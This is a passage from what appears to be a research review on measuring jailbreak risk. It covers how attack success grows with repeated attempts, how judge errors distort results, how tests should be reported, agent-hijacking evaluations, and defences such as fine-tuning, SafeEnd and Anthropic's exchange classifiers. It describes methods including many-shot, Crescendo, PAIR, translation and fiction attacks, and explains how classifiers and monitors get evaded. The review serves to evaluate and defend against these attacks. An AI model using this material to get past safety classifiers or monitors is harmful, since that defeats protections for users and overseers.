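| Variations (N) | Replies to each (M) | Chance of at least one unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 64% |
| 4 | 5 | 33% |
| 1 | 20 | 10% |

An attacker who tries only one variation has a 90% chance of picking a useless one, in which case more replies don't help. A tester who sends one wording thousands of times can therefore miss a weakness that a few dozen wordings would reveal.

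Biroli models this with barriers, an idea from the physics of particles that need a random burst of energy to escape from a trap. The probability that a reply is unsafe is

p = e^(−A − H/T)

Here A is the request's basic barrier, which is the same for all its variations, H is an extra barrier that differs at random between variations, and T is the temperature setting. The model caps *p* at 1. With A = 2, H = 3 and T = 1, *p* is e^(−5), or 0.7%. A variation with H = 0 has a *p* of e^(−2), or 14%, the highest possible for that request. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the effect of H but doesn't change the effect of A, so the first variation's *p* falls to 0.03% while the second's stays at 14%.

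Both barriers vary across requests. The model describes this variation with five numbers: the average and spread of A, the average and spread of the quantity that sets how high H tends to be, and the correlation between A and that quantity. With these numbers, the model predicts the success rate for any combination of N, M and T.

Biroli fitted the model to five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using up to 400 AdvBench requests. For combinations of up to 100 variations and 100 replies, the predicted success rates were off by 3.6 percentage points on average. Fitting each of the 400 requests separately, which takes 800 numbers instead of five, reduced the error only to 3.4 points. Adjusting for average resistance also put all five models' results on the same family of curves, whose shape depends on how much resistance varies across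 requests.

### Is it really a power law?

Biroli's model predicts that the exponent keeps rising as N grows. In this model, the logarithm of a request's average *p* follows roughly a bell curve across requests. This makes extremely hard requests rarer than a Beta distribution would suggest, so the attacker runs out of them sooner.

The next table shows the exponent measured on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two judges scored the same replies, and the stricter one flagged far fewer.

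| Variations tried (N) | Exponent, lenient judge | Exponent, strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

Doubling the number of variations reduces the unbroken share by about 20% if the exponent is 0.33 and by 46% if it is 0.89. A forecast that assumes 0.33 when the true exponent is 0.89 will therefore underestimate the success of an attacker who has thousands of attempts.

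The exact Beta formula also produces a rising exponent at first, so a rise alone doesn't refute the Beta law. In the invented set, the exponent is 0.19 at N = 30 and 0.33 at N = 100, then levels off just below 0.5. The measured exponent shows no sign of levelling off by N = 3,000, which is the evidence against the law.

Biroli tested several formulas more directly by fitting them to results from up to 100 variations and using them to forecast the unbroken share at up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the barrier model's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2. The Beta law's were off by a factor of 1.6 on the smaller Qwen model and 1.9 on the larger one. The barrier model also had the smallest error both when Biroli used the stricter judge and when he counted an answer as unsafe only if both judges agreed.

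To make these forecasts, Biroli collected 300 replies to each of 100 variations, or 30,000 replies per request. The longer attack used to check the forecasts needed only 10,000. The result is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but forecasting this way doesn't take less data than a large test. Feng and colleagues used only 100 replies per request, although they forecast over a shorter range.

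Biroli's findings also cover a narrow set of conditions:

- **Models.** The tests used no commercial models, and only the two Qwen models faced 10,000 variations.
- **Type of variation.** Most experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model, which an ordinary user can't do. Biroli tried changes to the text itself on just one model, with up to 100 variations. The same kind of model fitted those results, but with different constants.
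- **Strength of the noise.** Biroli adjusted the noise for each model so that typically 1% to 5% of attempts succeeded. The five numbers therefore describe a model under one kind and level of noise, and aren't fixed properties of the model.
- **Kind of attack.** The theory assumes that each variation is drawn independently. It doesn't cover attacks that learn from earlier replies, such as Crescendo, and Biroli didn't test variations that reword the request.

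Still, the rising exponent could explain both deviations that Hughes and colleagues saw in commercial models: the bend in GPT-4o's curve and the forecasts that were too low. The choice of formula may matter little when forecasting the risk at ten times as many variations. On the smaller Qwen model, the Beta law and the barrier model were equally accurate up to about 300 variations. But a developer who relies on a fixed exponent to forecast the risk at 100 times as many variations could seriously underestimate it.

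### Does growth ever become exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack changes the law altogether. They propose a more general formula for the unbroken share:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C · e^(−μN) · N^(−ν)

The constant μ depends on the hardest requests. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law N^(−ν) remains. If an attack is so strong that even the hardest request has a *p* of 10%, e^(−μ) is 0.9, and after 100 attempts the exponential part alone shrinks to 0.9^100, or 0.003%. Halder and colleagues saw this faster growth in risk when they added optimised attack text to requests sent to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Results for an OpenAI model under attack stayed close to a power law.

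Biroli offers a simpler explanation based on the hardest request in the test set. Once the attack has succeeded on all the others, the unbroken share is the chance that this one is still unbroken, and for any single request that chance falls exponentially. In Biroli's data for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the change to exponential decline came after roughly 100 variations with the lenient judge. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the requests, larger subsets followed the slower curve for longer, which shouldn't happen if the attack itself caused the change.

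This account explains Biroli's own results convincingly, but it doesn't settle what happened in the other study, because Halder and colleagues used attack text optimised to produce unsafe answers, which the barrier model doesn't cover. Such an attack could well raise *p* for every request, as they claim. Testing this would require running the same optimised attack on test sets of different sizes to see whether the change moves.

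The dispute also affects how to read a 100% success rate. Even if an attack succeeds on all 159 requests in a test, a larger list would probably include harder requests, which might take many more attempts.

### Calculating ASR@N from a test

A tester can measure ASR@N directly by making N attempts at each request and counting the requests with at least one unsafe answer. That uses each set of replies only once. A better method collects M replies to each request, where M is at least N, and calculates how often a random selection of N of them would include an unsafe one. (M here is the number of stored replies, not Biroli's replies per variation.) If *k* of the M replies are unsafe, the estimate for that request is

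1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. If two of ten replies are unsafe and N = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three replies. All three are safe in 56 of those, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. If fewer than N replies are safe, every selection includes an unsafe one and the estimate is 100%. ASR@N is the average of these estimates over all requests.

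Putting the observed rate of 2 in 10 into the usual formula is simpler and gives 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, but this method's estimates are too low on average. Suppose a tester wants ASR@3 and collects three replies to each of many requests that all have a *p* of 20%. The correct value is 49%. The simple method scores a request with no unsafe replies as zero. It scores a request with one unsafe reply as 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%, even though that request did fail within three attempts. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the simple method gives 37%. The formula with combinations is unbiased, so it averages to the correct 49%.

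With 100 replies per request, a tester can use the unbiased formula to estimate ASR@N for any N up to 100, but needs a forecasting method for N = 1,000. Judging errors also build up as N grows. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that resending unchanged requests seemed to succeed 100% of the time when the check only searched for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time with a stricter judge.

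Zhang and colleagues, who used this formula, warn that it describes an attacker's chances only if the replies come from "genuinely different attempts". They learned this from a fault in their own test. One of their attacks rewrote each request in a fixed way, so all 100 attempts at a request used identical text. The model also ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, so its replies differed only through small rounding effects from batching. The 100 attempts therefore amounted to one attempt repeated. The replies looked normal to the researchers because each was a real answer from the model. The researchers raised the temperature to 1 and reran all the experiments.

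They now recommend counting the distinct replies to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. In their corrected main results, the typical value was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value is a reason to check the test, but it doesn't always mean the test is faulty, since a filter that blocks a request may return the same refusal every time.

Two replies that differ only in their last sentence count as distinct, so a high value doesn't prove that the attempts were independent either. In the Thinking Machines Lab experiment described earlier, the texts that differed because of batching all shared their first 102 tokens. A model usually begins to refuse or comply well before that point, so a tester should also check whether the openings vary.

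## How should a safety test be designed and reported?

A good safety test uses many different requests, tries each one in several separate attempts, and uses a judge whose error rates the tester has measured. The tester also has to report whether a figure such as 20% is a share of replies, requests or conversations. The September 2026 system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic meet some of these conditions, and OpenAI's also gives results for repeated attempts.

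### How the choice of judge changes the result

In one experiment from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, researchers sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023. They sent each request 100 times without a jailbreak, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. Three automated judges decided which replies were successes, and a request counted as a success if at least one of its 100 replies did.

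The simplest judge looked for refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of replies. The third was a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which followed written criteria and gave each reply a score:

score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 if the reply is a refusal and 0 if it isn't, and s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 of how specific and how convincing the reply is. Any refusal scores zero. A reply rated 3 on both scales scores 0.5, which just misses the threshold for success.

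The next table shows the share of requests that each judge counted as successes. The last two columns cover two attacks on three small models. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and the other put them inside a layered science-fiction story.

| Judge | No jailbreak, one reply | No jailbreak, 100 replies | Translation attack | Fiction attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
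| Search for refusal phrases | 0% | 100% | 96.0% | 66.0% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% | 62.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 0% | 50% | 2.7% | 37.3% |

One of the researchers also read replies from the 100-reply experiment and put the success rate at about 42%, or 21 of the 50 requests. This review was informal and subjective, but its count was within four requests of the Qwen3 result. Many of the other apparent successes were probably not useful answers. Some replies were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

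The translation attack shows that a search for refusal phrases can fail almost completely. The researchers read 50 of the replies from the model Vicuna and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English. Those replies contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful information.

The Qwen3 judge found 56 successes in 150 for the fiction attack, while the classifier found none, so Qwen3 isn't always the strictest of the three judges. The researchers didn't check either judge against independent human labels, so the table shows how much the judges disagree but not how often each is right.

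A judge can also be biased if it wrote the attack prompts. In the same study, Qwen3-30B wrote the prompts for a persuasion attack and then judged the replies. It found a success for all 50 requests to Vicuna, while the classifier found nine. This doesn't prove that Qwen3 favoured its own prompts, but a separate judge would have ruled that out.

### How a judge's mistakes add up

False alarms from the judge add up over repeated attempts, as noted earlier. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 safe replies is

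1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

If a test makes 100 attempts at each request, keeping false successes below 5% of requests would require a judge that wrongly flags no more than about one safe reply in 2,000. By the rule of three, the judge would have to classify about 6,000 hand-labelled safe replies without a mistake to show that it is this accurate.

False alarms can also swamp the rate for single replies. If α is the true share of unsafe replies, f is the share of safe replies that the judge wrongly flags, and d is the share of unsafe replies that it detects, then

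reported rate = d·α + f·(1 − α)

If 0.1% of replies are unsafe (α), and the test flags 1% of safe replies (f) and 95% of unsafe ones (d), the reported rate is 1.09%. That is about 11 times the true rate, and about nine in ten of the flagged replies are safe.

In principle, a tester can correct the result by solving the equation for α, but in this example a tester who believed f was 0.8% instead of 1% would estimate the true rate at 0.31%, about three times its actual value. When failures are rare, it's safer for a person to read every flagged reply, as Hughes and colleagues did in their best-of-N tests. This removes false alarms but not missed failures, so someone also has to read a random sample of the replies that the judge passed.

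### When the answer is wrong

A model can stop refusing and still give a useless answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, so the researchers used questions with known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse school mathematics or multiple-choice biology, by instruction or extra training. They then applied eight kinds of attack and checked the answers the models gave when they didn't refuse.

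The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't count as mistakes.

Without restrictions, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.9% of the school mathematics questions correctly. Under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request until it works, accuracy fell to about 8%, a tax of 91%. The highest tax in the study was 92%. When the researchers instead cancelled the restriction with a direct instruction, accuracy didn't fall, so the restriction itself wasn't the cause. The tax didn't consistently rise or fall with model size or question difficulty.

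For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Nikolić and colleagues relied on the model's real safety training. They reworded mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, and controlled for the odd wording with versions about unicorns and magic potions. PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, but some attacks reduced the model's accuracy by up to 26%.

Many-shot jailbreaking had almost no jailbreak tax (loss of accuracy in the model's answers), although it succeeded less than 20% of the time on the biology questions with Llama 3.1 70B. A many-shot attack leaves the request intact, while attacks that rewrite it may damage it or distract the model. The examples were also about the forbidden subject, and a real attacker may know too little about it to write them.

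Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate (ASR) and its jailbreak tax, the accuracy lost in the answers it gets, so ranking attacks by ASR can be misleading. Suppose one attack gets an answer 99% of the time with 8% accuracy, and another gets one 20% of the time with 94% accuracy. The first produces a correct answer in about 8% of attempts and the second in about 19%. But accuracy hardly matters for threats or harassment, where the text itself does the harm. A tester therefore has to define success separately for each type of harm.

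### What to put in the report

The record that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends runs to several pages. The following items make the most difference for the attacks and retries discussed so far:

- The list of requests and how the tester chose them, including whether they kept only requests that the model refused at first.
- The number of attempts per request, including restarts and discarded messages, and the rule for stopping.
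- The number of turns allowed, and whether the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Single-turn and multi-turn rates need separate columns, since Cisco's ranking of models changed between the two.
- The model version, temperature, system prompt and any filters. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the system prompt used on claude.ai than through the API without one.
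- The judge's version, instructions and both of its error rates, and whether it also guided the attack.
- The number of unsafe replies to each request, from which readers can calculate ASR@N themselves.
- The result for the unchanged requests with the same number of attempts.

The last item prevents an attack from getting credit for what repetition alone would achieve. With no attack, repetition took Llama 2-7B from 0% to 50% under the Qwen3 judge, so an attack that reached 50% with 100 attempts per request would have added nothing.

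In the same study, the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna reversed when the number of replies allowed changed. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies, while the fiction attack succeeded on 32% with one. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five replies, the rewriting attack succeeded on 16% and the fiction attack on 66%. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

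A developer can publish results for each request without publishing dangerous text. The report can identify each request by a number and a category, and list how many attempts were made and how many replies were unsafe.

### Why more replies can't replace more requests

Suppose 10% of a large set of harmful requests get an unsafe answer 80% of the time and the rest never do. The average *p* is then 8%. A tester who can collect 1,000 replies could divide them in several ways.

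| Requests | Replies to each | Typical error in the estimated average | Chance of including no vulnerable request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 percentage points | almost zero |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 percentage points | 0.003% |
| 10 | 100 | 7.6 percentage points | 35% |

With only ten requests, the tester has a 35% chance of seeing 1,000 safe replies in a row. Someone who treated these as 1,000 separate tests of the whole set would conclude with 95% confidence that the average *p* was below 0.3%, when it is 8%.

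The typical error (the standard error, in statistics) comes from this formula:

typical error = √( V/R + W/(R·M) )

R is the number of requests and M is the number of replies to each. V, the variance of *p* between requests, is 0.0576 here, and W, the average of *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.016. More replies to each request shrink only the second term, so even with 10,000 replies to each of the ten requests, the typical error would be 7.6 points.

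One reply per request gives the best estimate of the average, but the average doesn't determine how risk grows with retries. The tester also needs repeated replies for at least a random subset of the requests.

A tester can use the bootstrap to calculate an uncertainty interval. They randomly draw requests from the tested list, allowing repeats and keeping each request's replies together, until the new list is as long as the original. They then recalculate the rate, repeat both steps thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates. This interval reflects both the choice of requests and the randomness of the replies.

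When a test includes similar requests, its effective sample size is smaller than the number of requests. The 50 requests in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* came from a list that earlier researchers had cleared of near-duplicates, but three still ask for help hacking into a government database. A model that refuses one of these will probably refuse the others.

### Why a conversation has to start again

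In a multi-turn test, one attempt is one whole conversation. Saving the first four turns of a five-turn conversation and sampling only the fifth reply many times takes less compute, but it measures the risk after one particular history, which may be very different from the risk of the whole attack.

In an invented two-turn attack, the model's first reply gives the attacker something to build on 20% of the time. The second reply is then unsafe half the time. After any other first reply, it is unsafe only 1% of the time. The chance that a new conversation succeeds is

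0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 10.8%

A tester who saved a first turn and resampled the second reply would measure 50% if the first turn was promising and 1% if it was unpromising. More samples would make either estimate more precise but no closer to 10.8%.

A fair repeat of a multi-turn attack starts with an empty conversation and lets the attacker, whether a person or a program, adapt to the model's new replies from the first turn. If testers resend the attacker's old messages instead, a message may refer to something the model wrote only in the original conversation and no longer make sense.

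### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two kinds of jailbreak test, both run without the finished product's safety filters. The first uses a fixed set of attack prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and gives one refusal rate per category with a 95% interval. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that this lowers the earlier models' scores, so the test probably exaggerates Astra's improvement. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that wasn't used in Astra's training.

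The second test is much closer to what a determined attacker would do. Automated attackers hold multi-turn conversations with the model and adapt to its replies. The model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all *n* attempts, so the pass rate is 1 − ASR@N with N = *n*. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models.

For long conversations about mental health and self-harm, the same document instead reports the share of the model's messages that follow OpenAI's policy. Even when this share is high, many conversations can contain a failure. If 99% of messages were safe and failures were independent, about 18% of conversations with 20 model messages would contain at least one unsafe message.

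In its announcement of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI gives a single figure, a refusal rate of 91.5% on cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how much retrying would help an attacker.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 separates single-turn from multi-turn tests. In single-turn tests, the model gave slightly fewer harmless responses than Claude Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In multi-turn tests, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. An average over all topics could have hidden both changes.

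The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 shows why the method a developer uses to calculate its intervals matters. For single-turn tests, which Anthropic defined as one reply to one message, it reported harmless rates of 98.45% ± 0.46% with standard thinking and 99.06% ± 0.36% with extended thinking. The combined rate was 98.76% ± 0.29%. We get that margin if we treat the two results as independent. If both modes answered the same requests, which seems likely, the true margin could be as wide as 0.41 percentage points, because a poorly chosen list of requests would affect both results in the same way.

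### What government institutes have added

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which contains some of the clearest evidence that safety tests should be repeated. It covers attacks on AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website that the agent reads while working for someone else. These attacks aren't jailbreaks in the usual sense, but the same statistics apply.

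CAISI tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five harmful tasks. The attacks' average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each try, practically all of them would have succeeded within 25 tries. The 80% rate therefore shows that some attacks almost never worked.

The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, so the average also combined trivial failures with serious ones. For this reason, CAISI recommends looking at each task separately.

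New attacks made a bigger difference than repetition. CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks specifically for this model, then tried them on tasks the team hadn't used during development. The success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. A tester who had repeated only the old attack might have measured its success rate precisely and still underestimated the risk.

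The two institutes later helped analyse a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so a single failure reveals little about it, and the differences in failure rates are more informative. Attacks that worked on more resistant models also tended to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse, so a test built from attacks on a weak model can make a strong one look safer than it is.

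The Astra system card also includes Gray Swan's tests, with results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests of the same kind of attack, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attempts. The two tests used different attacks, so we can't convert one number into the other, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's result would probably expect far fewer successful attacks than Gray Swan found.

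### What repeated tests cost

Long contexts are expensive to test because the provider charges for all the text the model reads. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*).

A many-shot test with 200 requests and 100 attempts at each would take 20,000 attempts. If each attempt used 70,000 tokens of examples and produced a 300-token reply, the test would cost about $5,600 for input and $120 for output. If the model wrote ten times as much because it reasoned before replying, the output would cost $1,200.

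Caching makes the input much cheaper. The provider stores a stretch of text, and later requests that begin with the same text can reuse it. Storing text costs $5 per million tokens and reusing it costs $0.20. If all 20,000 attempts used the same set of examples, the input would cost about $280, but the results would all depend on that set, which might be unusually strong or weak.

A better plan is to prepare 100 sets of examples and use each set once with every request. All 100 attempts at a request then have different examples, and the tester still pays the full storage price only 100 times. The input would cost about $314 if each stored set stayed available while the tester worked through the 200 requests.

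Conversations benefit less from this approach because each one develops differently. Suppose a conversation has ten turns of about 1,000 tokens, 800 of them written by the model. Without caching, 20,000 such conversations would cost about $7,000, excluding the attacker model and the judge. Human review could cost more than either test. At one minute per reply, reading 20,000 replies would take 333 hours. Reading only the 2% that a judge might flag would take less than seven hours.

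These sums are small for a company that trains frontier models, so cost is a weak excuse for publishing only single-attempt rates. They matter more to independent researchers, who may want to test ten models under several settings. These researchers could save money by sending every request once in a short context, then running the repeated long-context test on a random subset. Choosing only requests that had already produced failures would help them find more failures, but it would overstate the average failure rate.

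## Which defences work against attacks that build up in the context?

Several defences sharply reduce the success of attacks that build up in the context, but few have been tested against attackers who could retry and adapt. Anthropic's classifiers, which check each reply together with the conversation before it, have been tested hardest. People made about 198,000 attempts to get past the latest version and found one serious weakness. Extra training and added safety text have also stopped most many-shot attacks, though mainly in tests that didn't measure retries.

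### The first defences against many-shot jailbreaking

In 2024, Anil and colleagues tested whether more of the usual safety training would stop the attack. They measured the attack's effect at several stages of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept of the power law but left its slope unchanged. The models became less likely to misbehave after a short prompt, but additional examples still made a harmful answer more likely.

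The researchers then added the attack to the training. They fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to attacks with up to ten examples, and tested it on attacks with up to 30. They also used attacks with up to ten examples in the reinforcement learning of Claude Instant, another Anthropic model. The intercept again rose and the slope stayed the same, even when attacks made up half the training prompts.

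How much a higher intercept helps depends on the slope. If K is zero in the power law, doubling C multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 and 16 when α is 0.25. This may stop the attack if the examples no longer fit in the context window. But Anil and colleagues warn that an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining the examples with another jailbreak. They conclude that a lasting defence has to flatten the slope or raise K, the part that no number of examples removes.

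Changing the prompt worked better than training. On deceptive requests with 205 examples, the attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defence. Putting examples of refusals before the prompt cut this only to 54%, while a written warning before and after the prompt cut it to 2%. Anil and colleagues didn't measure how the warning affected ordinary use, and they don't describe any test with retries or with an attacker who knew about the warning. When they published that April, Anthropic already had defences against the attack on its own systems.

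### Training that flattens the slope

In 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks, each with 8 to 65 examples and an appropriate reply at the end. Half of these attacks used the standard speaker labels and half used made-up ones. The rest of the data was ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, which the researchers included to preserve harmless in-context learning.

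They also tested input cleaning, in which the company that runs the model strips the official speaker labels from a user's text. The attacks on cleaned input used made-up labels. The table shows the share of replies to the longest attacks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated inappropriate, with each figure based on 100 attacks.

| Test set | No defence | Input cleaning | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
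| Harmful requests, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Training almost eliminated the failures. On three of the four sets, it also stopped added examples from making the harmful answer more likely. On the first set of harmful requests, added examples still had that effect, and the researchers project that failures would return at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. An attack of that length would fit in the model's context window, since Kim and colleagues gave the same model contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, although the researchers describe it as four times the window's length.

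Ackerman and Panickssery believe the made-up labels explain why training changed the slope here and not in 2024, because models trained without them didn't generalise beyond the training data. The length of the training attacks may also matter. Ackerman and Panickssery tested on up to 48 examples, within the range covered in training, while Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten and tested on up to 30. Neither study shows that the slope stays flat when an attack is much longer than those used in training.

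The trained model could still learn from harmless examples. In one test, it had to work out from up to 64 examples how to turn a string of ones and zeros into a string of "evens" and "odds". It did as well as the original model, though this test is fairly easy after training on number puzzles. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests than before. But in long harmless conversations, Sonnet preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the trained model's 22%, apparently because of differences in style.

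The tests didn't cover retries, because the researchers had the model pick its most probable token at every step. The attackers could change the speaker labels but couldn't otherwise adapt to the defence.

### Adding one refusal at the end

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* proposes SafeEnd, a defence that needs no training. It adds the same short example of a harmful question and a refusal to every input, directly after the user's request. Under the paper's theory, examples act like a small amount of training, so this one pushes the model back towards refusing.

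The next table shows attack success rates on HarmBench requests before and after adding SafeEnd, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

| Model | Many-shot | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% → 4.2% | 77.0% → 0% | 60.0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% → 3.5% | 48.8% → 0% | 42.0% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% → 4.5% | 46.0% → 0% | 89.3% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% → 4.2% | 57.0% → 0% | 36.4% → 0% |

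On Llama, the refusal example worked best at the end of the context, where the many-shot attack succeeded 4.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% when the refusal was in the middle and 58.0% when it was at the start. This fits Dai and Patel's finding that the last examples have the most influence. It may also explain why refusals placed before the prompt did little in 2024, while a warning on both sides of it worked well.

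SafeEnd adds about 0.05 seconds per reply and has little effect on ordinary performance. Llama's average score on seven ability tests fell from 33.9 to 33.6. Wrongful refusals hardly changed in most tests, although Qwen's rate on one set of harmless questions rose from 1.6% to 3.2%.

SafeEnd stopped every Crescendo and X-Teaming attack on all four models. This is surprisingly good, because these attacks are designed to try again after a refusal, and SafeEnd let through about 4% of the simpler many-shot attacks. A judge that looks for unsafe text would also pass a reply that ignored the user and responded to the added example. The small loss on ordinary tasks suggests that this was uncommon, but an outside group should repeat the test. The number of examples in the many-shot attacks is also uncertain. The paper labels these results as coming from 32 examples, but elsewhere it gives the same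 undefended rates for 64 examples on Llama and, apparently, 256 on Qwen.

SafeEnd was tested against Crescendo and X-Teaming, which adapt to a model's replies, but not against an attacker who knows about the added example. The paper calls for tests with more adaptive attackers. It doesn't report how attack success grows with the number of attempts.

### Classifiers that check the exchange

A developer can also add a separate classifier that estimates whether text is harmful. The system blocks the exchange if the score is too high. This can stop an unsafe answer even after the context has led the model to stop refusing.

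*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's version, with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that this system refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23%. The output classifier also couldn't see the user's question, and some harmful replies look harmless without it.

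The Anthropic team therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks the reply in the context of the conversation while the model is still writing. Since checking every exchange with a language model is expensive, the latest version works in two stages. A linear probe, which is a simple formula applied to the guarded model's activations, scores every exchange at almost no cost. If the score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange as well, and the system combines the two:

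final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

About 5.5% of traffic reached the second stage. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The researchers also trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one unusual word wouldn't stop a harmless reply.

Paid testers attacked each version with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A weakness counted as serious if one strategy got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The table compares the versions and lists their costs relative to the separate classifiers.

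| Version | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The figures in the top row come from a later implementation of the original design, so the refusal rate there differs from the 0.38% reported in 2025.

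The reduction in compute is clear, but the evidence that the latest version is the hardest to break is weaker. If testers found weaknesses at the same rate as in the top row, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer versions together had eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original rate, which is better evidence that checking replies in context helps. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but testers learn from their failures. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

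The testers were searching for a strategy, which can be reused once someone finds it, so one weakness in 198,000 attempts also doesn't mean that an attack has a one-in-198,000 chance of working.

Still, this test allowed both retries and adaptation. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the latest version, and none found a strategy that got answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. They may have missed one, since nobody in the paid programme found such a strategy against the two-classifier version either, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

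The results come from Anthropic and cover only weapons that could cause mass casualties. They also provide little evidence about very long contexts, because the researchers cut the contexts to 20,000 tokens when they compared probes and classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges. The longest many-shot attacks by Anil and colleagues used nearly 70,000 tokens.

The 0.05% refusal rate, or one in 2,000 queries, comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be lower. Scientists may see more wrongful refusals than other users, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

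### Monitors for whole conversations

A conversation monitor looks for danger that builds up over several messages. *THRD* (2026) reports that more than 70% of multi-turn attacks got past detection on the first turn. Its defence combines the risk of the current message with the conversation history and the model's response. This kept attack success rates low against several attacks that search for better messages as they go, but the paper says the defence could still be improved by reducing computation and wrongful refusals.

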